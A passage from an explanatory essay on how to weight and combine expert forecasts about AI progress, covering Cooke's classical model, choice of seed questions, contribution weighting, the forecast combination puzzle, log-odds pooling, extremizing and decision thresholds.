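The participant who answered 30%, 50% and 70% divided the range into fractions of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and scores 0.55. Halving the distance between the low and high values, to 40%, 50% and 60%, raises the score to about 1.15. Answering 5%, 50% and 95% scores 0, because that answer is no more informative than the background range. The analyst averages the scores over all the questions. For quantities that people think about in multiples, such as time horizons, measuring the intervals on a logarithmic scale makes more sense.

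A participant's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, provided the calibration score reaches a cutoff:

weight = calibration score × information score, or 0 if the calibration score is below the cutoff

Suppose the practitioner gave the wider ranges, with an information score of 0.55, and the forecaster gave the narrower ones, with 1.15. Multiplying each information score by the calibration score gives about 0.38 for the practitioner and 0.0007 for the forecaster, so the forecaster would get 0.2% of the weight even without a cutoff. To get equal weight, the forecaster would need an information score of about 630. Each halving of the ranges adds only about 0.6, so that would take about 1,000 halvings. Narrower ranges would probably also miss more true values, which would lower the calibration score further.

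Cooke designed the method so that calibration affects an expert's weight more than information does. Within a panel, information scores typically differ by a factor of less than 3, while calibration scores differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. Among 322 experts in studies from before 2006, Hanea and Nane found information scores between 0.25 and 3.81.

The cutoff is there so that a participant's best strategy in the long run is to state what they really believe. The theory doesn't determine its value, so analysts often use 0.05 or 0.01, or choose whichever cutoff makes the combined forecast do best on the seed questions. That last option often leaves only one or two people with any weight.

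At a cutoff of 0.05, the forecaster in the example gets no weight and w is 1, so under this method we defer to the practitioner. If the two records were swapped, w would be 0 and the forecaster would override. With only two experts, the classical model often gives one of these extremes. It can also reject both, which isn't rare. In Hanea and Nane's data, 73% of the experts scored below 0.05, and Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 later applications were statistically accurate.

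Cooke still records the reasoning of people with zero weight, and a forecaster can still use what they know as inputs to a model.

### Choosing seed questions about AI

Most advice on seed questions comes from fields where an analyst can find an unpublished report and ask about its contents. In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues recommend questions that draw on the same knowledge as the main question, have the same format, and are neither easy to guess nor impossible to judge. They prefer predictions to questions about the past, and they want at least two people who know the field to check the list, though those people can't then take part. Hanea and Nane advise using at least 15 questions where there is time.

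Questions about the past are especially poor seeds in AI, because people who follow the field already know the answers. An analyst has to use predictions that will resolve soon or forecasts that people recorded earlier. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invited people to take a survey, which closed in January, on benchmark scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. Participants will soon be able to compare their answers with the outcomes. If they gave ranges from the 10% to the 90% quantile, the analyst can keep the method and change the expected shares to 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%.

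A new set of 16 questions could take four from each of these groups:

| Kind of question | Example | Who may have an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index on 31 March 2027 | Forecasters who extrapolate trends |
| Time horizons | The longest horizon at 80% success that METR has published by that date | Staff who have tried unreleased models |
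| Revenue | The combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic on that date | Staff who have seen internal figures |
| Results inside a laboratory | The share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete unaided in March 2027 | Laboratory staff, unless outsiders get the same past data |

All of these are quantities that can take many values, as the method requires. A yes-or-no question such as "Will AI solve another Millennium Prize Problem this year?" doesn't fit. Cooke proposed a version for such questions, but analysts have seldom used it and it needs many more seeds. A score on a test with 15 problems is also unsuitable. If a participant's median is one problem solved, their 5th percentile can only be zero, and the model would treat that as a 5% chance of solving fewer than zero.

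Both sides must also answer at the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute's questions on time horizons and the survey in AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) were both still open when news of a strong new model arrived, which gave later respondents an advantage. An analyst should collect sealed answers on a single day.

Results from inside a laboratory need the most care. Anthropic's polls of its own staff would make bad seeds, because staff would be supplying the answers they were trying to predict. A figure the company may choose not to publish is also risky, so an outside evaluator should agree in advance to collect it. Staff may already know how the next model performs, which is a fair advantage if the dispute is about that model. If the dispute is about 2030, the seeds should resolve after the models now in testing have come out, or staff will earn weight for information that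 will be useless by then.

### How the questions can pick the winner

Three members of the AI Futures Project did well on the 2025 survey. Jonas Vollmer came 10th of 413 people, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. Compared with other respondents, they did particularly well on Cybench, the hacking test, and on public concern about AI. Vollmer's worst result was on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software bugs, and Larsen's and Kokotajlo's were on RE-Bench, which tests AI research tasks. In each case, they expected faster progress than occurred. An analyst who had asked only about hacking would have rated them more highly than one who had asked only about software bugs or AI research.

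The classical model magnifies this effect. Suppose a forecaster and a practitioner answer twenty questions, ten about benchmarks and time horizons and ten about revenue and laboratory results. The forecaster is surprised by one high value in the first ten and four in the second ten. The practitioner is surprised by four in the first ten and one in the second.

| Seed questions the analyst uses | Forecaster's calibration score | Practitioner's calibration score | Result at a cutoff of 0.05 |
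|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and time horizons | 0.68 | 0.008 | Override the practitioner |
| Revenue and laboratory results | 0.008 | 0.68 | Defer to the practitioner |
| All twenty | 0.014 | 0.014 | Neither qualifies |

The analyst's choice of ten questions moves w from 0 to 1. The full set shows that both people are overconfident, since each expected one high surprise in twenty questions and had five.

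The best protection is to choose the mix of questions before anyone sees the answers and base it on the dispute. If the dispute is about how fast AI speeds up research, laboratory results and time horizons are the closest match, and revenue is a more distant one. Each side can propose questions for every group, and a third person can draw equal numbers from both lists at random. The set should also include quantities that people who expect fast progress have overestimated, such as public concern. Otherwise a bullish participant could score well during a boom without knowing much.

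### When ten questions count as six

The calibration score assumes that seed questions are independent, but in AI they usually aren't. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey are correlated, perhaps because they all measure one underlying capability. One unexpectedly strong model can exceed a participant's high value on all five in the same week, and the score would count this as five independent mistakes.

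In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated seeds linked by a common cause. The usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. The correction replaces N with a smaller effective number of questions. In three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seeds carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If the surprises on every pair of questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, adding more questions of the same kind can never provide more information than about 15 independent ones.

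If the ten AI questions in the first example counted as only six, the forecaster's value of 2N × I would fall from 17.3 to 10.4, and its calibration score would rise from 0.0006 to 0.015. The practitioner's calibration score would rise from 0.68 to 0.83. The practitioner would still score higher, but by a factor of about 50 instead of more than 1,000, and a cutoff of 0.01 would no longer exclude the forecaster.

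The correction can't show why the forecaster underestimated the pace of progress. Calleo explains that when every outcome exceeds expectations, the expert may be biased or one shared surprise may have raised all the outcomes together, and a single set of outcomes can't fully distinguish the two. People who underestimated AI in 2025 and 2026 may habitually expect too little, or they may have made reasonable forecasts before an unusually fast period. Seeds from several years would help to tell these apart, but few people have recorded forecasts of AI progress for that long.

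### Weighting people by what they add to the group

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, propose a method that needs no separate test. It uses the forecasts that a group has already made and asks how much worse the group would have done without each member. On a yes-or-no question, the group's forecast is the average of its members' probabilities, and its score runs from 0 to 100:

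group score = 100 − 100 × (outcome − average probability)²

contribution = average over the questions a person answered of (group score with them − group score without them)

People with a negative contribution get no weight. The rest get weight in proportion to their contributions.

One example is the 2022 tournament's question about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, with each group treated as one person. Domain experts gave the actual outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Their average, 5.45%, gives a group score of 10.6. The score would have been 4.5 without the domain experts and 16.5 without the superforecasters. The domain experts therefore contributed about +6 and the superforecasters about −6, so the domain experts would get all the weight, although their own forecast was very poor.

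A participant's contribution depends on who else is in the group. If a third participant had given the gold medal a 60% chance, the domain experts' contribution would have fallen to about −11, because they would have pulled the average down. Someone who joins a panel of slow forecasters can get a high weight just by being a little faster. An analyst who uses this method in a dispute should therefore choose the panel as carefully as the seed questions.

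This dependence on the group is also the method's main strength. People gain a lot by being right when most others are wrong, but little by getting an easy question right along with everyone else. Contributions therefore pick out people who know something the others don't, whereas an ordinary accuracy score also rewards agreeing with a well-informed crowd. Budescu and Chen tested the method on 104 events using the 420 volunteers who had each answered at least ten questions. A little over half had positive contributions. The method did better than a plain average. About 60% of the gain came from choosing whom to include, and the rest came from giving more weight to the best of them.

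Weights can also change as questions resolve, so someone who loses all their weight can earn it back. Budescu and Chen applied this version to professional forecasts of European inflation from 1999 to 2011. Of the 76 people who had made at least ten forecasts, 20 forecast well almost throughout and 39 forecast poorly. Another 15 had poor average scores but helped the group in about 63% of the quarters, often because they did well in one period and badly in another. A practitioner who understood one generation of AI models but not the next could have a similar record.

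In the same study, the professionals predicted economic growth worse than someone who gave every outcome the same probability. Weighting the professionals hardly helped. About 41% of the forecasters improved the group's forecasts of inflation or growth but not of both. An analyst should therefore be wary of using a person's record on benchmarks to weight their forecasts of revenue.

Contribution weighting works best when many people repeatedly answer the same questions, so it suits a standing panel such as LEAP better than a dispute between two people. The classical model can score two people because it measures each person's calibration against outcomes, not against the rest of the group.

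## How far a track record can be trusted

An analyst who doesn't want to score either forecaster can average the two forecasts (w = 0.5). Weights based on past performance are worth the effort only if they beat this average on questions the analyst didn't use to set them.

### Performance weights against equal weights

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared the two kinds of weight in 33 studies that had used the classical model since 2006. Each study had 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Combined forecasts were scored by multiplying their calibration and information scores, and performance weights did better in 32 of the 33 studies. But that test is too easy, because the weights were tested on the same seed questions used to set them.

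A fair test needs new questions, but the answers to the questions the studies were about, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea, may not be known for decades. Colson and Cooke therefore held back a fifth of the seed questions. With ten seed questions, for example, there are 45 ways to hold back two. For each way, they calculated the weights from the other eight questions and scored the combined forecast on the two held back, then averaged the 45 scores. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do that well only about one time in 1,000.

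*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 42 of them. The score for performance weights was typically 1.63 times the score for equal weights, compared with about 3.4 times in the easy test on the first 33 studies.

Performance weights scored higher overall than equal weights because their ranges were narrower, though no better calibrated. On the held-back questions, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights and about 0.5 for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. They helped most in panels with one outstanding expert. When the method gave all the weight to one person, its overall score was typically 2.0 times that of equal weights, compared with 1.4 times otherwise.

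The advantage of performance weights is smaller for someone who needs only a single number. Cooke and colleagues measured how far each method's median was from the truth. Compared with performance weights, equal weights gave errors about 13% larger, and the usual shortcut of averaging everyone's medians gave errors 65% larger. Most of the gain over averaging medians therefore came from asking people for ranges and combining them in full, which requires no track record. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined ranges was close to 200.

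### Clemen's objection and Cooke's reply

Years earlier, the decision analyst Robert Clemen had questioned the method in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008). He asked whether it gives experts a reason to be honest on every question and how well it works on questions that weren't used to set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights won in 9 of 14 studies, but coin flips would do at least as well about 21% of the time.

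Cooke's *Response to discussants* (2008) confirmed half of Clemen's figures but argued that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights. His *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (2013) explains why with a coin example. Suppose one expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The two experts fit the tosses equally well, so they get equal weight and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the first expert fits the other nine tosses better and gets 80% of the weight. The combined forecast for heads rises to 68%, leaving only 32% for the removed tail. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the combined forecast gives the removed result only a 32% chance in either case.

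Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 larger studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. The criticism of Clemen's test is sound, but Cooke invented the method and co-wrote most of the evidence for it. Other researchers have had mixed results. Colson and Cooke report that Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies and none when they later tested 40, though Lin and Cheng used Clemen's approach and their code didn't reproduce some published scores.

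Performance weights can be better on average and still be unreliable in any one dispute. A study of how gases disperse in the atmosphere had 23 seed questions, more than most studies have. Removing a single question could change one expert's weight from 77% to as little as 41% or as much as 100%. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from every possible set of 13 of the 16 seed questions. Seven of the 20 experts each got all the weight with some sets and none with others.

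Despite this instability, luck alone doesn't explain all the differences between experts. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, which removes any real difference in skill. If only luck separated the experts, the real panel's average calibration score would beat 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck alone could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels.

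### Why economists prefer the simple average

Economic forecasters can check their forecasts against results every quarter, so their records are much longer. Even so, economists have found it very hard to beat a simple average of the forecasts. Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013), in *Combining expert forecasts*, tried many ways of weighting the forecasts of professionals surveyed by the European Central Bank. Few beat the simple average for growth or unemployment. The results were better for inflation, but a few methods will win by luck when many are tried, and after allowing for this, Genre and colleagues cautioned against assuming that the gains would last. Qu, Timmermann and Zhu, in *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?*, searched a large set of Bloomberg surveys for individuals who could beat the average of their peers and found very little evidence of any.

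Simple averages of forecasts often do better than averages weighted by past accuracy. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, because the weights ought to help. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) describes Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis's explanation that, if the best weights are nearly equal, estimating them adds more error than using them removes.

Suppose the forecaster's average squared error is 1.5 and the practitioner's is 1, and that their errors are independent. The average squared error of the combination is:

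(1 − w)² × 1.5 + w² × 1

The best weight on the practitioner is 0.6, which gives an error of 0.60. Equal weights give 0.625, only 4% worse. An analyst who doesn't know the true errors has to estimate the best weight from past questions. If the errors are normally distributed, an estimate from ten questions typically misses 0.6 by about 0.15, which makes the combined error about 10% higher than the minimum. The analyst needs more than 20 questions before the estimated weight does better than equal weights.

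The formula also shows why moderate changes in the weights hardly matter. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) concludes more generally that two sets of weights must be surprisingly different before the combined forecasts differ meaningfully. Modern methods haven't changed this much. In *The Simulacrum* (2026), a neural network that had learned to combine two standard forecasting models was more accurate than a plain average of the two in only 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the data.

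Cooke's results and the economists' can be reconciled. Most of the experts in Cooke's studies were poorly calibrated, so finding the well-calibrated ones could help a lot. Professional economists mostly see the same published data and make similar errors, so choosing among them helps less. Some AI disputes resemble the economists' case. LEAP's experts and superforecasters, for example, gave almost the same forecasts of time horizons, so weighting one group above the other would change little. The weights matter much more when people disagree as much as Ryan Greenblatt and Anthropic's staff did in April 2026.

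### How many questions it takes

The record needed to tell two people apart depends on how large the gap between them is and how much it varies from question to question:

questions needed = (2 × standard deviation of the per-question difference ÷ gap in average score)²

The 2 means the gap must be at least two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck. If two people's average Brier scores differ by 0.02, and the difference between their scores on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15, the required number of questions is (2 × 0.15 ÷ 0.02)², or 225. But with 225 questions, a real gap of 0.02 has only an even chance of reaching two standard errors. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 450 questions.

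The next table uses the same gap and standard deviation.

| Independent questions | Standard error of the gap | Chance that the worse forecaster has the better record |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.047 | 34% |
| 38 (the number resolved from the 2022 tournament) | 0.024 | 21% |
| 100 | 0.015 | 9% |
| 225 | 0.010 | 2% |

Larger gaps take far fewer questions to detect. The gap of 0.034 between superforecasters and a public survey, mentioned at the start, would take about 80 questions, and a gap of 0.1 would take only nine.

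The classical model has the same problem. In the 2013 paper, Cooke simulated a severely overconfident expert, whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time. This expert got a higher calibration score than a perfectly calibrated one 14% of the time with ten seed questions and 24% of the time with five.

### Professionals against bots

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has had a team of professional forecasters compete against AI systems, or bots, in a series of tournaments. The questions cover subjects such as politics, economics and technology. The ten bots on the team are those that did best on a separate set of questions, so luck in choosing the team doesn't affect the comparison. Each question's score depends on the probabilities that the teams gave to what happened:

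score = 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

In spring 2026 the professionals led the bots by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 4.87-point lead for the professionals to a 2.37-point lead for the bots. That implies a standard deviation of about 18 points on a single question, so a 1.25-point lead would reach two standard errors only after about 850 questions.

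In the summer tournament, the professionals led the bots by 0.26 points, according to Wilson. On a yes-or-no question, that is like the professionals giving the actual outcome a 50.13% chance when the bots gave it 50%. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear 93.5% of the time. A lead this small would need roughly 600 times as many questions to reach two standard errors.

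A track record was much more useful for excluding weak forecasters than for ranking strong ones. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points per question, and choosing the top ten by their results on other questions in the same tournament narrowed that gap by almost 12 points. But in the spring tournament, a record of about 300 questions wasn't long enough to clearly separate the top ten from one another.

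Earlier tournaments also show that a convincing record can go out of date. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led the bots by 20 points (interval 11.4 to 28.6), far too much to be luck. By early 2026 they had lost most of that lead, as bot makers moved to newer models and better ways of using them. An analyst who ignored the bots in 2026 because of their 2025 record would have rejected forecasts about as good as the professionals'.

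### Four surprises or one

For probabilities, the record can be turned directly into a weight. Take the four AI questions from the 2022 tournament and divide the probability that domain experts gave each outcome by the probability that superforecasters gave it. The ratios are 2.3 for MATH, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for the Olympiad. If an analyst starts with no preference between the groups and the four questions are independent, the ratios multiply:

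2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Odds of 65 to 1 give the domain experts 98% of the weight. That is close to overriding the superforecasters after only four questions.

The questions weren't independent, because better language models raised all four results. If they share a single cause, the analyst has really seen one surprise and should use a typical ratio instead of the product. The geometric mean of the four ratios is about 2.8, which gives the domain experts 74%. Using the geometric mean is the same as raising the product to the power of 1/4, and intermediate cases have powers between 1/4 and 1:

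odds = (product of the ratios)^a

| Power a | What it assumes | Odds | Domain experts' weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The record is irrelevant | 1 | 50% |
| 1/4 | The four results share one cause | 2.8 | 74% |
| 1/2 | The four results count as two | 8 | 89% |
| 1 | The four results are independent | 65 | 98% |

A simple way to choose a is to divide the effective number of questions by the actual number. If every pair of questions has the same correlation ρ, then:

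effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With four questions and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 1.6, a is 0.4, and the domain experts get about 84%. Four results are too few to measure the correlation, so the analyst has to judge it. A value near 1 is more plausible than one near 0, because all four tests measure language models from the same few years.

The odds compare the two groups only with each other. With a = 1, a third forecaster who had given each of the four outcomes a 50% chance would get 97% of the weight in a comparison with both groups.

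Picking four questions out of 38 after seeing the answers is also risky. Over all 38, the groups performed almost equally well. AI questions are the right ones to use in a dispute about AI, but their result should count for less than if the analyst had chosen them beforehand.

### From next year to the next decade

A long record can be a poor guide if the dispute is about a different kind of question. The Forecasting Research Institute hoped that the 2022 tournament would show whose views on long-term risks to trust. It sorted participants into quarters by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero. The most accurate participants weren't consistently more or less worried than the others, so choosing them wouldn't settle the dispute.

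Nobody yet knows whose estimates for 2100 are right, so this result doesn't show whether short-run skill carries over to long-range forecasts. The tournament questions that resolve in 2030 will give the first evidence on whether people who were accurate after two or three years are also accurate after eight.

In AI, accuracy on short-term forecasts is probably only weakly linked to accuracy on long-term ones. A one-year benchmark question mostly tests whether someone has noticed the current trend, while a ten-year claim depends much more on when and why the trend will change. Suppose two people both expect AI time horizons to double every four months until 2029, but one expects progress to continue after that and the other expects it to stall for lack of chips or money. Their records will be identical until 2029, however many questions they answer, even though their forecasts for 2036 differ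 enormously.

Small errors in the rate of progress also compound. The difference between a seven-month and a four-month doubling time is a factor of 2.4 after one year and more than 7,000 after ten. The one-year record helps show which rate is right for now, but it is weak evidence of whether either will last.

The slow forecasters of 2022 may have learned from their mistakes, in which case their old record exaggerates how slow they are today. Superforecasters did become more bullish between 2025 and 2026, but their spring 2026 forecast of time horizons updated only the starting point and still implied the older, seven-month doubling time.

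An analyst can check any forecaster for this mistake by calculating the growth rate the newest forecast implies. If that rate matches recent data, or the forecaster gives a specific reason for a slowdown, the old errors should count for much less. If the forecaster has moved the starting point but kept the old growth rate, the old errors are likely to recur. The same check works for a practitioner who expected too much in 2025 and has since postponed every date by a year.

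### A rule for shrinking the weights

The simplest way to allow for doubt about a track record is to move the weights part of the way back to equal. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of 50 years of research, describes a method that works with Brier scores, in which each forecaster's weight is proportional to 1 ÷ (average squared error)^k. A k of 0 gives equal weights, and larger values favour the forecaster with the better record. With Brier scores of 0.111 and 0.145, k = 1 gives the better forecaster 57% of the weight and k = 2 gives 63%.

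Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, pull each person's weight towards one based on past performance, while also giving less weight to forecasts far from the group's centre. Their method beat the alternatives they tried on Walmart sales and on economic forecasts. In a dispute between two people, both are equally far from the midpoint, and one version of the method reduces to:

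w = (0.5 × d² + s × λ) ÷ (d² + λ)

Here s is the weight implied by the track record, d is each forecast's distance from the midpoint, and λ is how far the analyst trusts the record. If s is 0.9 and d² equals λ, w is 0.7. If the forecasts are twice as far apart, w falls to 0.58. The weights move closer to equal as the disagreement widens, because putting too much weight on the wrong person does more damage when the forecasts are far apart.

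For disputes about AI, where records are short and questions move together, a workable rule has two parts. One is to shrink the odds that the record suggests:

odds = (odds from the record)^(a × r)

As before, a corrects for correlated questions. The value of r, also between 0 and 1, reflects how closely the record matches the dispute. It could be 1 for the same kind of question over the same period, 1/2 for a different measure or a period of a few years, and 1/4 or less for a ten-year claim. These values are judgments, and the analyst should fix them before calculating the result. On the four AI questions, with a at 1/4, the domain experts would get 74% in a dispute about next year's benchmarks, where r is 1. They would get 63% with r at 1/2 and 56% with r at 1/4.

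With fewer than about 20 effective questions, w should also stay between 0.25 and 0.75. The next table shows how much average squared error each choice adds compared with the best possible weight. In the last two columns, one side's typical error is three times the other's, and all errors are independent.

| Weight on the side with the better record | Both sides are equally accurate | The side with the better record really is more accurate | The better record was luck, and the other side is more accurate |
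|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 178% | 178% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 25% | 469% |
| 1 | 100% | 11% | 900% |

Raising a weight from 0.75 to 1 helps little when the record is right and does a lot of harm when it is wrong. The limit also changes the result in the classical model's first example, in which ten AI questions counted as six. Even after that correction, the practitioner's calibration and information scores would give them 96% of the weight. The limit reduces this to 75% and leaves the AI forecaster with 25% until more questions resolve.

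## Combining the forecasts and deciding whether to override

After settling on weights, an analyst still has to combine the two forecasts into one number, and should also check whether that number would change what anyone does. If it wouldn't, there is no point in arguing about whether to override the practitioner.

### Two ways to average

For a date or a quantity, the formula (1 − w) × F + w × P is enough. Uplift and other multiples are better averaged on a logarithmic scale, which puts the midpoint between 1.55x and 4x at about 2.5x, compared with 2.8x for an ordinary average.

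For probabilities there are two common rules. The plain average applies the same formula to the percentages. The other rule averages log odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the analyst averages their logarithms:

pooled log odds = (1 − w) × ln(F ÷ (1 − F)) + w × ln(P ÷ (1 − P))

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will pass some milestone by the end of 2027, and a practitioner gives 70%. The odds are 0.25 and 2.33, and their natural logarithms are −1.39 and 0.85. Averaging the logarithms with equal weights gives −0.27, which converts back to a probability of 43%. With a weight of 0.8 on the forecaster, the average is −0.94, or 28%. Averaging the probabilities directly gives 45% with equal weights and 30% with 0.8 on the forecaster.

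The two rules differ much more when one forecast is extreme. If the forecaster says 40% and a practitioner with a weight of 0.1 says 0.1%, the plain average is 36% and the log-odds average is 26%. If the practitioner says "one in a million" instead, the plain average is still 36%, but the log-odds average falls to 15%.

The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* objects to letting one unreliable source have that much influence. It also notes that averaging log odds can produce probabilities that don't sum to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging log odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, while averaging the probabilities gives each a third.

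But a plain average can give too little weight to people who have good reason to be sure. A commenter on the essay gives the example of ten people estimating a lottery ticket's chance of winning. If nine say one in 100 million and one says one in ten, the plain average is about one in 100. Another commenter simulated experts who watch the same evidence arrive but stop at different times. Averaging log odds did better than a plain average because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from people who had seen more. Disputes between forecasters and laboratory staff are often like this, since staff see the next model first.

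Averaging log odds is a good default for a yes-or-no question when both sides have thought about their numbers. Averaging the probabilities directly is safer when the question has several possible answers, or when a practitioner says "0.1%" to mean "never".

### Separate evidence and shared evidence

Both rules always give an answer between the two forecasts, but sometimes the right answer is outside that range. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of an event that starts at 50%. Two experts collect independent evidence, and each lowers the probability to 25%. Each expert's evidence favours "no" by three to one, so the combined evidence favours "no" by nine to one, and the probability should be 10%.

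The right way to combine two forecasts depends on whether they rest on separate evidence. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), two experts predict the next flip of a coin that may be biased in any direction. Each has seen one flip come up heads, so each gives heads a two-thirds chance. The combined forecast should be two thirds if they saw the same flip and three quarters if they saw different flips.

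Forecasters call this outward push extremizing. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives two reasons for it. The first is that someone who believes an event is 95% likely can err downwards by a lot but upwards by only five points, so random errors pull a plain average towards the middle. Averaging log odds arguably avoids that problem. The second reason applies whether one averages probabilities or log odds. People hedge because they know they have seen only part of the evidence, but the group has seen more of it than any one member, so the combined forecast should hedge less.

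An analyst can extremize two forecasts with one extra number, a:

final log odds = b + a × (pooled log odds − b)

Here b is the log odds of the base rate, the probability both people would have given before seeing their own evidence. If they have the same evidence, a is 1 and nothing changes. If their evidence is entirely separate, a is 2. For cases in between, *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) gives two equally informed experts a weight of a = 2 ÷ (1 + ρ), where ρ is the correlation between what they know. This weight is an approximation here because the paper's formula uses a slightly different scale. If two people both say 70% and the base rate is 50%, the combined forecast is 70% with the same evidence, 76% with a correlation of 0.5 and 84% with separate evidence.

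Many methods push the forecast away from 50%. Lichtendahl and colleagues argue for pushing it away from the base rate instead. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%.

The base rate can matter more than anything else in a dispute. Suppose the forecaster says 20%, the practitioner says 70%, and their evidence is independent. If the base rate is 50%, the forecaster has evidence against the milestone and the practitioner has evidence for it, and the combined forecast is 37%. If the base rate is 10%, both have evidence for it, and the combined forecast is 84%. Few questions about AI have a base rate that both sides would accept, so extremizing can do a lot of damage.

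Shared evidence can even mean that the plain average is already too extreme. In an example adapted from Lichtendahl and colleagues, two experts start with no idea how often borrowers default. One sees two loans that both default and gives the next loan a 75% chance of defaulting. The other sees one default in two loans and gives 50%. The average is 62.5%. If the four loans were all different, three defaulted and the right forecast is 67%. If one loan was in both samples, there were only three loans and two defaults, and the right forecast is 60%.

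Extremizing has worked well on large groups. Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, tested a log-odds method with one adjustable number on more than 1,300 experts' forecasts of 69 geopolitical events, and it beat several widely used methods. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) gives a theoretical reason to expect that slight extremizing helps more often than it hurts. But two people arguing about AI have often read the same METR charts, and in some cases one side's model already includes the other side's numbers. The AI Futures Project's uplift forecast and Kwa's estimate both used figures from Anthropic, so an analyst who averaged either with the staff's 4x would count Anthropic's evidence twice.

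So a should normally be 1 in these disputes. An analyst who wants a higher value should be able to name the evidence that each side has and the other lacks.

### Does the answer change a decision?

Doctors face a similar question when they consider ordering a test. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* advises ordering one only if the result could change the patient's treatment. For example, a patient with typical chest pain on exertion has a 90% chance of heart disease. An abnormal exercise test raises that to 98%, and a normal one lowers it to 76%. Most doctors would start treatment at 76% anyway, so the test wouldn't change that decision.

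To apply this to a dispute about AI, the analyst needs the probability above which a precaution is worth taking. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give the rule for weather forecasts:

threshold = cost of the precaution ÷ loss it would prevent

Suppose the milestone in the first example would expose a company to a $10 million loss, and a $3 million security upgrade would prevent that loss. The upgrade is worth buying if the probability of the milestone is above 30%. The log-odds average is 43% with equal weights, so the company should upgrade, but it falls to 28% with a weight of 0.8 on the forecaster, in which case the company should wait.

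The expected gain from upgrading, in millions of dollars, is 10 × probability − 3. At 43% the company gains about $1.3 million by upgrading, and at 28% it loses about $0.2 million. A mistake near the threshold therefore costs little on average, and the company shouldn't spend long working out whether the probability is 28% or 32%.

The analyst can also work out the weight at which the decision changes, which here is about 24% on the practitioner. The rule for short track records keeps the practitioner's weight at 25% or more, so a short record can't justify waiting in this case, but a long one or a full override could.

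The two possible mistakes rarely cost the same. In medicine, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, use a formula that separates them:

threshold = 1 ÷ (1 + B ÷ H)

B is the benefit of acting if the event happens, and H is the harm of acting if it doesn't. For the security upgrade, B is $7 million (the $10 million loss avoided minus the $3 million cost) and H is $3 million, so the threshold is again 30%. In the next table, the cost stays at $3 million and the loss varies.

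| Loss the upgrade would prevent | Threshold | Override the practitioner (20%) | 0.8 on the forecaster (28%) | Equal weights (43%) | Defer to the practitioner (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 10% | Upgrade | Upgrade | Upgrade | Upgrade |
| $12 million | 25% | Wait | Upgrade | Upgrade | Upgrade |
| $10 million | 30% | Wait | Wait | Upgrade | Upgrade |
| $5 million | 60% | Wait | Wait | Wait | Upgrade |

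In the first row the company can ignore the dispute, even though the two forecasts are 50 points apart.

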